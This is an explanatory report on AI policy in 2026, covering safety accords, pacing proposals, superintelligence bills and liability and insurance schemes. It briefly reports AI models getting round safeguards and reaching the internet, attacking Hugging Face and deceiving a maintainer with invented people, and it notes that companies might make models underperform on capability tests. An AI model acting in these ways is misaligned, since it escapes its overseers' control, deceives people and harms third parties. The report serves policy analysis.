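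On 3 December the task force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

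The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. In June officials were worried about people using models to hack, and by December they were also asking companies to stop models from breaking into systems on their own.

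However, the means of enforcement had become weaker. A company faces no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Each company hires its own auditor, which usually creates a conflict of interest. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

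### Secret licensing or cooperation?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes these steps together as a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It argues that a president with this power could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's, or demand changes to a model's output about politics. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had designated a supply chain risk in February. Some observers suspected that the June letter was part of that dispute.

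The public record doesn't confirm or rule out that suspicion. The government gave Anthropic an order but, two weeks later, only made a request of OpenAI. The difference could reflect a grudge against Anthropic, but officials may also have learned from the disruption in June, or a request may have been enough because GPT-5.6 was not yet on sale. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining what threat it saw and what a company must do about it. Until it does, even a fair decision will look like favouritism to the company that loses.

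The administration presents its approach as an alternative to regulation. At the launch of the accord, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The approach has some advantages. Anthropic and the government agreed on new safeguards in 18 days, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it. Through the accord, six companies also promised audits that federal law doesn't require.

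But the events of June are a poor example of cooperation succeeding without regulation. The government acted quickly because it had a law with criminal penalties, and OpenAI agreed to a request after seeing how that law had affected its competitor. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the result "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He had found the Biden administration's AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. His criticism carries some weight because he would not normally side with the Center for American Progress.

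The two sides are closer than they seem on whether the government needs some power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent law. Some bills in Congress would create such a law.

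The department could do part of this without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control stating the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer knows the threshold. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The technique in Amazon's report would have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models could already do the same things.

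Even with published standards, export law would be poorly suited to preventing loss of control. It restricts who may access a model, but the risk in July came from what the model did when its own developer ran it. A letter like the one to Anthropic could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from accessing the research model that attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI's American employees could have continued the test.

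## Limits on the pace of AI development

A rule about release takes effect when a company is about to release a model, which may by then have spent weeks inside the company helping to build its successor. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) collects some of the figures that companies have disclosed. Anthropic's models write more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025, and AI leads 26% of its AI research and development. Over five months this year, the number of working days that OpenAI's agents did per researcher rose elevenfold.

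This work already seems to be speeding up progress. In its November study, METR estimated Anthropic's speed-up at roughly 2 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, had not expected this so soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

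Suppose a company trains a new generation of models every six months, and testers need ten weeks to examine each one. If research becomes five times as fast, a new generation arrives about every five weeks, and the model is nearly two generations old by the time the testers finish. AI could speed up the testing too, but people would then be relying on AI to evaluate the new models.

Amodei thinks extra time is more useful now than in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause. In his September essay, he compared studying the safety of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can use them to study how such behaviour arises. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

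### What a law could limit

The simplest rule would limit the growth of training compute, for example by barring companies from more than doubling their largest training run each year. Inspectors could check this using the same chip records and workload tests they would need to enforce a compute threshold. But if better methods make training three times as efficient each year, even a company that never increased its compute could soon train much more capable models.

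The experiments that produce better methods also need compute, so *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's chips that it uses for capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check their reports. In one example, capabilities research falls from 64% of the company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the company can still earn money from its chips.

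A cap on the share of compute used for research allows more research as companies buy more chips. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute doubled every ten months, as Nvidia's did in Epoch AI's estimate, its research compute would return to its old level after about 21 months. The auditor would also have to decide what counts as research on capabilities. The auditor can tell from power readings that a chip is training a model, but not whether the training is meant to make the model safer or more capable, and often it is meant to do both.

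**Capability.** The draft SAFE AI Act would let officials limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. Capability growth is closest to what legislators care about and probably the hardest to measure. Evaluators' tests are running out of tasks that the best models fail, and a company near its limit would have a reason to let its model do badly on them. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office mentions the bill's emergency power to stop dangerous models but not the power to limit capability growth.

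OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over n positions

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI.

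A regulator could calculate perplexity with little compute and wouldn't need hard test questions. But Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between companies, doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability and misses improvements made after pretraining. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), the AI Futures Project adds that companies could cheat by raising a model's perplexity without making it less capable. For example, a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose a developer trains a model with a perplexity of 4 to assign a probability of one in a million to each of the 2% of tokens that contain a Z. Its perplexity rises to about 5.1, but it is just as good at hacking. A regulator could make this harder by secretly choosing the text used to measure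 perplexity.

**Human oversight.** A law could also require people to direct or approve a minimum share of AI research. A company can produce such a figure, as Anthropic did with its 26%, but someone has to decide when AI "leads" a project. Counting approvals would be easier but nearly useless, because an engineer can approve hundreds of changes a day without reading them. Inspectors could instead add faulty changes to the review queue and count how many the engineers notice.

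### A wait between one model and the next

Amodei's preferred limit is a waiting period. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal use.
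3. Evaluators inside every frontier company would have access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Companies could not train or use models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved as well.

The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He doesn't want to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI) altogether, because the term covers a wide range of activities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his examples. One is using models to write code that filters data, which AI companies have done for years. In the most extreme case, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would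 build its own successor, without any person intervening or understanding what was happening. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it happen.

A regulator can verify a 60-day wait more easily than it can measure a model's intelligence. The company would record a hash of the finished weights on the day training ends, and evaluators inside the company could check the logs to see who had used the model and for what. Deciding which models have to wait is harder. Amodei's rule applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might split one large improvement into ten small steps and argue that none was significant.

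A Californian bill, SB 27, would close this gap by starting the waiting period whenever the weights of a frontier model change. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the developer could train and test the model during the wait, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security, but could not use it internally to automate frontier research. The bill would also cap the share of compute that goes to such research. Both limits would start on 1 April 2027, for developers that have both spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over 12 months and trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. They might therefore not apply to a newcomer that spends less, like DeepSeek. The AI Futures Project, which published the analysis, supports the bill and has advised one of its co-sponsors.

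The exception for safety work is reasonable, since delaying that work would defeat the purpose of the wait, but the exception could become a large loophole. If a new model finds a bug in the company's training software while checking it for security flaws, the next model will probably be better as well as safer. If customers can use the model during the wait, a competitor could use it for AI research before its developer is allowed to, unless the law forbids that too.

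### What the companies have done so far

Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January at the earliest, a delay of six weeks or more. The company wants to protect the weights better and improve the models' alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. No incident caused the delay, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

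Anthropic will also try a much shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Nobody outside the company can enforce this waiting period, which Amodei calls an experiment and may lengthen.

Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in September OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. These limits would change over time.

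Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors don't seem to have minded.

### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. It used a computer model of AI progress in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. The inputs are very uncertain, so the model gives a wide range of possible delays. The calculation assumes that Anthropic stops only the pretraining run and continues the rest of its research. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

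Two or three days is about 6% of six weeks. The estimate is plausible if better AI depends mainly on finding better methods, because Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for them and use what they find when the run starts in January. If it depends mainly on a larger pretrained model, the delay would slow progress more. The estimate also leaves out the benefit Anthropic hopes for. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft of the weights even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

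A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model. The effect is still smaller than the length of the wait suggests, since the company can continue its research with the previous model. If the new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days costs

lost time = W × (1 − 1/r)

With a 60-day wait (W = 60) and r = 1.2, the company loses 10 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses just over two. These losses add up over successive models, and they grow if each model is a bigger improvement on the last.

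| Limit | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months to the same two points | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

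In estimating the effect of the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same organisation's model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because an error in the model would affect both results. Amodei argued that a year or two would make a large difference, but on these estimates his waiting period would delay superintelligence by only a few months.

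### From an employees' letter to a ban

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei and several other Anthropic founders among the signatories. The letter was probably easier to sign because it asked for the ability to slow development rather than for a slowdown, and even people who think a slowdown will never be necessary could want that ability.

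On 3 September, the sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois called on the companies to negotiate a common pacing framework at once and let outsiders verify it (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The companies may not be free to do this by themselves, because competitors that agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. Amodei has written that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

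On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

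Penalties this severe need a precise definition of the offence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system has to meet only one of them. The first covers AI that shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

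The first definition is broad because matching people in many fields is much easier than exceeding the best of them in nearly all. The summary also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", so a prosecutor could argue that some of today's models are illegal. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

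A regulator could make the first definition more precise by choosing, say, 50 professions and comparing the AI with experienced practitioners in each. But it could make this comparison only after the company had built the system, which the ban is supposed to prevent. The second definition has the same problem, and nobody could safely run a full test of whether a system can overthrow a government.

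The bill therefore also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. These are easier to test for, but some are already common. Mythos 5 invented several people to deceive a software maintainer in July, so it seems to have one of them. Unless the department sets a minimum level for each characteristic, it would have to ban many models that people already use. The pause and the review of development plans seem more workable, because officials can enforce them before anyone has to define superintelligence.

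The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and gave medical breakthroughs as a reason to continue with others.

### Too much or too little?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. In August, Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue driving licences in the US. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies, help smaller competitors, and exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, according to Fortune (2026).

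The charge is less convincing against a waiting period than against a licence. A start-up can easily comply with a wait, which most burdens the company whose newest model is most useful for research, often the leader. Sacks has a stronger case against the fifth principle. Somebody would have to judge whether safety had improved enough to allow a more capable model, and the leading companies know far more about this than officials do. Lifland also dislikes this principle, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to support such judgements. He prefers caps on research compute.

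Slowing down also postpones benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If a year's delay led to five million deaths but lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the lower risk would still save, on average, about 80 million of the eight billion people alive today. Opponents can reasonably doubt that a year would reduce the risk by that much, or that the risk is large. Most pacing proposals would let people keep using existing models.

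Other critics think that a slowdown won't happen. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of one and that Elon Musk would never slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). According to Parekh (2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*), Musk and Altman both endorsed Amodei's call within hours in September. An endorsement doesn't commit them to slowing down, however, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the call. Amodei himself rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

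Some safety advocates consider this much too timid. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the November essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, while he himself wants to stop the car. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years. The AI Futures Project's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

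Their criticism of the 14-day wait is fair if the wait is meant to prevent a catastrophe by itself. But it has some value as a trial, because it will show whether a company can keep a new model out of its own research and whether evaluators can confirm that it has done so. A longer, legally required wait would depend on both. Professional forecasters don't expect much more pacing than this soon. A Swift Centre panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing will delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by a year or more, according to Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

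## Liability and compulsory insurance

Limits on the pace of AI development require officials to set a maximum speed. Under a liability rule, each developer decides how fast to go but has to pay for the harm its AI systems cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, argue that liability suits a technology whose risks are disputed. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated can go ahead at its own expense, and legislators don't have to agree in advance on the right precautions.

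### Negligence and strict liability

Most accident law rests on negligence. The victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. A defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident. If a $1 million monitoring system removes a 1% chance of a $500 million accident, P × L is $5 million, and a company that didn't buy the system was careless.

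Nobody knows P for a frontier model, so a court might instead look at what other developers do. That could excuse risky practices that are common, such as the set-up behind AISI's incident in July 2026. But courts don't have to accept common practice as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

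Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm, not that the defendant was careless. American courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. They have not settled whether training or testing a frontier model counts as unusually dangerous.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for a careful developer. Suppose a company takes every reasonable precaution, but each large test of its agents still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong. Under negligence, the company owes nothing for the resulting harm, so liability gives it no reason to run fewer tests. Under strict liability, it pays every time, so it has a reason to run fewer tests or invent better precautions. Strict liability also means the victim doesn't have to establish what the company's staff knew and when.

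Critics usually object that strict liability discourages useful products, because the developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. Weil and Arnold answer that excessive litigation is less of a worry when the event that triggers liability is clear and rare, as it would be for extreme harm.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't, and a research model that never goes on sale doesn't count as a product under the directive.

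### The liability bills

The draft SAFE AI Act's clause on liability for models' unintended actions bears directly on loss of control. In an ordinary negligence case, a developer could argue that it couldn't have foreseen what its agent did, which is plausible when the agent finds a route its designers overlooked. The clause's effect will depend on which unintended actions the final wording covers and whether victims must still prove carelessness. The bill also includes civil penalties, but such penalties normally go to the government rather than to victims. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the bill as a floor for state law, so states could adopt stricter liability rules.

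Other proposals would change who can sue and how. The CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, would remove some of the obstacles that third parties face when they sue an AI developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are the likely victims of an escaped AI agent, and they have no contract with the developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal right to sue both the developer and the company that deploys the system. It would also require foreign providers to register a legal agent, so that American victims have somebody to sue. In September, Senate negotiators wanted a federal duty of care for AI companies, but Stan reported that their draft would also override state AI laws.

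The Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill for strict liability. Victims could sue individually or as a group for up to six years after discovering an injury, and developers could not force them into private arbitration. The bill would also void contracts that make someone else pay a frontier developer's damages. Weil and Arnold would give developers and their customers wide freedom to divide liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who had no chance to negotiate. That exception covers most of the harm that matters for loss of control, so the two positions are fairly close.

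An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit lawsuits against AI developers over "critical harms", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer that met the reporting requirement could therefore cause a disaster through ordinary carelessness and still be protected. Slow monitoring like OpenAI's in July might well count as careless but not reckless.

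Weil and Arnold oppose trades of this kind. They say that giving up liability in return for such light duties would be historically unusual, and that a protected company would have little reason to take any precaution the law doesn't list.

### A company that can't pay

Even a perfect liability rule can't make a company pay more than it has. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it might cause. What it expects to lose each year is

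expected loss = probability of the accident × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets

A hypothetical company has $50 billion in assets, and its work has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm. It could halve that chance by spending $200 million a year.

| Who decides | Expected loss per year | Saving if the risk halves | Worth $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
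| The company, uninsured | $50 million | $25 million | No |
| The company, with $500 billion of compulsory cover | $500 million, paid as a premium | $250 million | Yes |

The uninsured company rationally turns down a measure worth more than 12 times its cost, because the victims bear any loss above $50 billion. Compulsory insurance priced at the true risk makes the company pay each year for a larger share of that risk, whether or not an accident happens.

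The $200 million measure pays for itself only if the company must insure for more than $400 billion. The insurer also has to notice the measure and cut the premium. If it charged a flat $500 million, the measure would not lower the premium. Insurance would then create what economists call moral hazard, because the company would have less reason to prevent accidents small enough for the policy to cover in full than if it had no insurance.

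Weil and Arnold point out that compulsory insurance depends on liability. An insurer pays what its customer owes, so if the law doesn't hold the customer liable for a harm, the premium won't reflect the risk of that harm.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required something similar of nuclear plant operators since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers then offered only $60 million of cover for a reactor, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

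The industry has since taken over the government's share. Each reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. With about 95 reactors, that comes to roughly $15 billion. If the damage exceeds the combined total of about $15.5 billion, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress has to decide whether taxpayers should help.

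In a serious nuclear accident, the companies give up most of their legal defences, and the operator's insurance pays even if a supplier was at fault. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has yet triggered the industry-wide payments, but a worse one could exhaust them. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, around ten times the total available under the American scheme.

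The researcher Cristian Trout proposed a similar system for AI in 2024. Developers alone would be liable for catastrophic risks, whether or not they were careless. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it. The rules would also cover events that could easily have become catastrophes, so they might apply to a near miss like the attack on Hugging Face. Making only the developer liable spares victims from suing a chain of companies that blame one another, and the developer is usually best placed to prevent the harm. But a customer who carelessly connected an agent to a power grid would owe nothing for any catastrophe that resulted.

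A liability cap below what a company could pay anyway also makes the company less careful, unless the insurer's inspections offset this effect. If the law capped liability at the nuclear figure of $15.5 billion, the company in the example would save less than $8 million a year by halving its risk, compared with $25 million if it had no cap and no insurance.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to use smaller accidents to charge developers for the catastrophes they risk. Punitive damages are money that a defendant pays on top of compensation. After a near miss, a court would set them according to the disaster that the same conduct could have caused:

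punitive damages = expected catastrophic harm ÷ chance of a near miss that reaches court

Suppose a careless practice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. If the practice has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a near miss that ends in court, the court would award $10 billion. A company that knew this beforehand would expect to pay 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which equals the expected harm. It could also afford the $10 billion award, but not the $10 trillion bill for the catastrophe.

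Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises several objections to this use of punitive damages. Courts have never tried it, and it might violate the constitutional right to due process. Juries would have to guess at tiny probabilities. Near misses that resemble the feared catastrophe may be hard to find, and a developer might decide that spending money on good lawyers is more worthwhile than spending it on safeguards.

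Very large punitive awards face a serious constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If a near miss did $5 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 2,000 times the compensation. A victim also has to want to sue. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, and a company in that position might prefer a quiet settlement to years in court. Still, no other liability design makes as much use of near misses, which provide nearly all the available evidence.

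### Spreading the cost over the industry

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and couldn't cover the damage, the others would pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each of them is. A formula could estimate this risk from their compute, the size of their models and their revenue from AI. The idea resembles the nuclear industry's shared payments, but Friedman models it on the associations through which American insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails.

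Friedman hopes companies would then watch one another, agree on common precautions and share their safety tools. At present a company that develops a good method for controlling AI systems gains little by giving it away. Competitors might need an antitrust exemption to cooperate like this. A company's rivals would normally pay only after it had run out of its own money, to prevent it from taking risks at their expense.

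Five companies like the one in the example could pay $250 billion between them, which is 5% of the $5 trillion instead of 1%. Four of them would expect to lose $200 million a year to the fifth company's risk, so halving that risk would save them $100 million. The fifth company would save another $25 million. The total of $125 million is too little to justify the $200 million measure, even if all five cooperated perfectly, though ten such companies would buy it. Real competitors would also have trouble inspecting one another, since each would suspect the others of looking for trade secrets.

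AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising more money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a high yearly return. If a catastrophe meets the bond's conditions, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. Because the money is set aside from the start, compensation up to that amount doesn't depend on whether the developer can pay.

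Each developer's payments would depend partly on an independent index of its safety practices. The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want four to six times that as a reward for the uncertainty, on top of the 2% itself:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could raise about $350–500 million. According to the article, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which is still at most a thousandth of the harm in the example.

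The conditions for a payout are hard to write. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing power, would release the money quickly, but the event chosen must reliably indicate a catastrophe. The article suggests combining the two, so that the event freezes the money and a court later confirms who is liable. Investors may also dislike the timing of a payout, because an AI disaster would probably bring down their technology shares on the same day.

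### A government indemnity

Trout proposes that the government insure risks too large for private insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a compute threshold, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In return, the government would cover their liability for a disaster. The US government has charged nuclear plants for such coverage before, but it set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, so running a plant more carefully did not lower its fee.

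Trout would base the fee on risk instead. Officials would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do, and experts would estimate its probability in a regular survey. If the experts estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a run of a given size would cause $1 trillion of damage, the fee would be $100 million.

The experts might be lazy or dishonest, so the survey would pay them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. They give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. Part of the reward depends on

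score = ln(actual share who gave the answer ÷ share that people predicted)

If people expected 20% to give an answer, it scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41, when 30% give it, and ln(0.5), or about −0.69, when only 10% do. The method works because people who sincerely hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than other people do, so each person should see their honest answer as the one most likely to be more common than predicted.

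Developers would take part because they know their own models best, but they would benefit from a low fee. Trout would therefore leave out a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and would make sure that most respondents were independent. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a formula that rewards projects with many backers:

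total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each c is one developer's contribution. A single developer that gives $4 million gets nothing extra from the government, since (√4)² is 4. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, and the government supplies the other $12 million.

This indemnity is in effect a tax on risk. Weil and Arnold consider such a tax impractical because nobody can measure AI risk before the harm occurs. The survey is an ingenious attempt to solve this problem, but it can reward respondents only for being honest, not for being well informed. In a 2023 survey of AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. A fee based on opinions that vary this much would depend heavily on whom the government asked. It might still be better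 than charging developers nothing, as is the case now.

### Would insurers make AI companies safer?

Private insurers have improved safety before. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electricity was new and they stood to lose money on every building they insured. Car insurers fund the crash tests that have shaped vehicle design for decades. Weil expects AI insurers to act similarly by charging more for models that are hard to evaluate, requiring fixes during the policy term, and reassessing a developer that starts a new frontier training run or publishes its model weights. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a much stronger financial reason to judge it correctly than an auditor paid by the developer.

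Insurance against hacking is a less encouraging case. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that this market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers, who mostly sent out questionnaires, never developed a good way to verify customers' security practices.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard it creates. This is more likely where companies would otherwise be badly careless, for example because they are judgment-proof, racing competitors or run by overconfident founders. It is also more likely for catastrophes that hit outsiders, because customers already punish companies for products that hurt the customers themselves. Frontier AI fits both conditions well.

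But Trout doesn't expect this benefit to come automatically. Insurers can fail to inspect properly, teach customers to satisfy checklists or hide information, and win business by charging too little. Trout therefore recommends a law that requires cover only for catastrophes and encourages a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the AI companies. The law would forbid a developer from using an insurer that it owns alone, because the developer would then be insuring itself.

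Weil, by contrast, expects competition to make prices accurate, since an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims. That is convincing for common accidents, but Trout has the better argument for catastrophes. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, an insurer that charges half the right price has a 98% chance of going 20 years without a claim (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98). Until a claim came, it would look efficient and could drive a more careful competitor out of business.

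A mutual with five or so members couldn't spread risk widely, and much of its money would come from the companies it insures. Its owners might also prefer lenient inspections, although each would pay for the others' disasters. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper but could gain from a law like this.

### Insurers are pulling out

For now, insurers are trying to avoid AI risk. According to CSIS, more than 60 property and casualty insurers asked American state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from their policies. The Information reported in April that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from the subsidiaries of large insurers. Many older policies cover AI only because insurers didn't consider it when they wrote them. The exclusions could become normal when customers renew.

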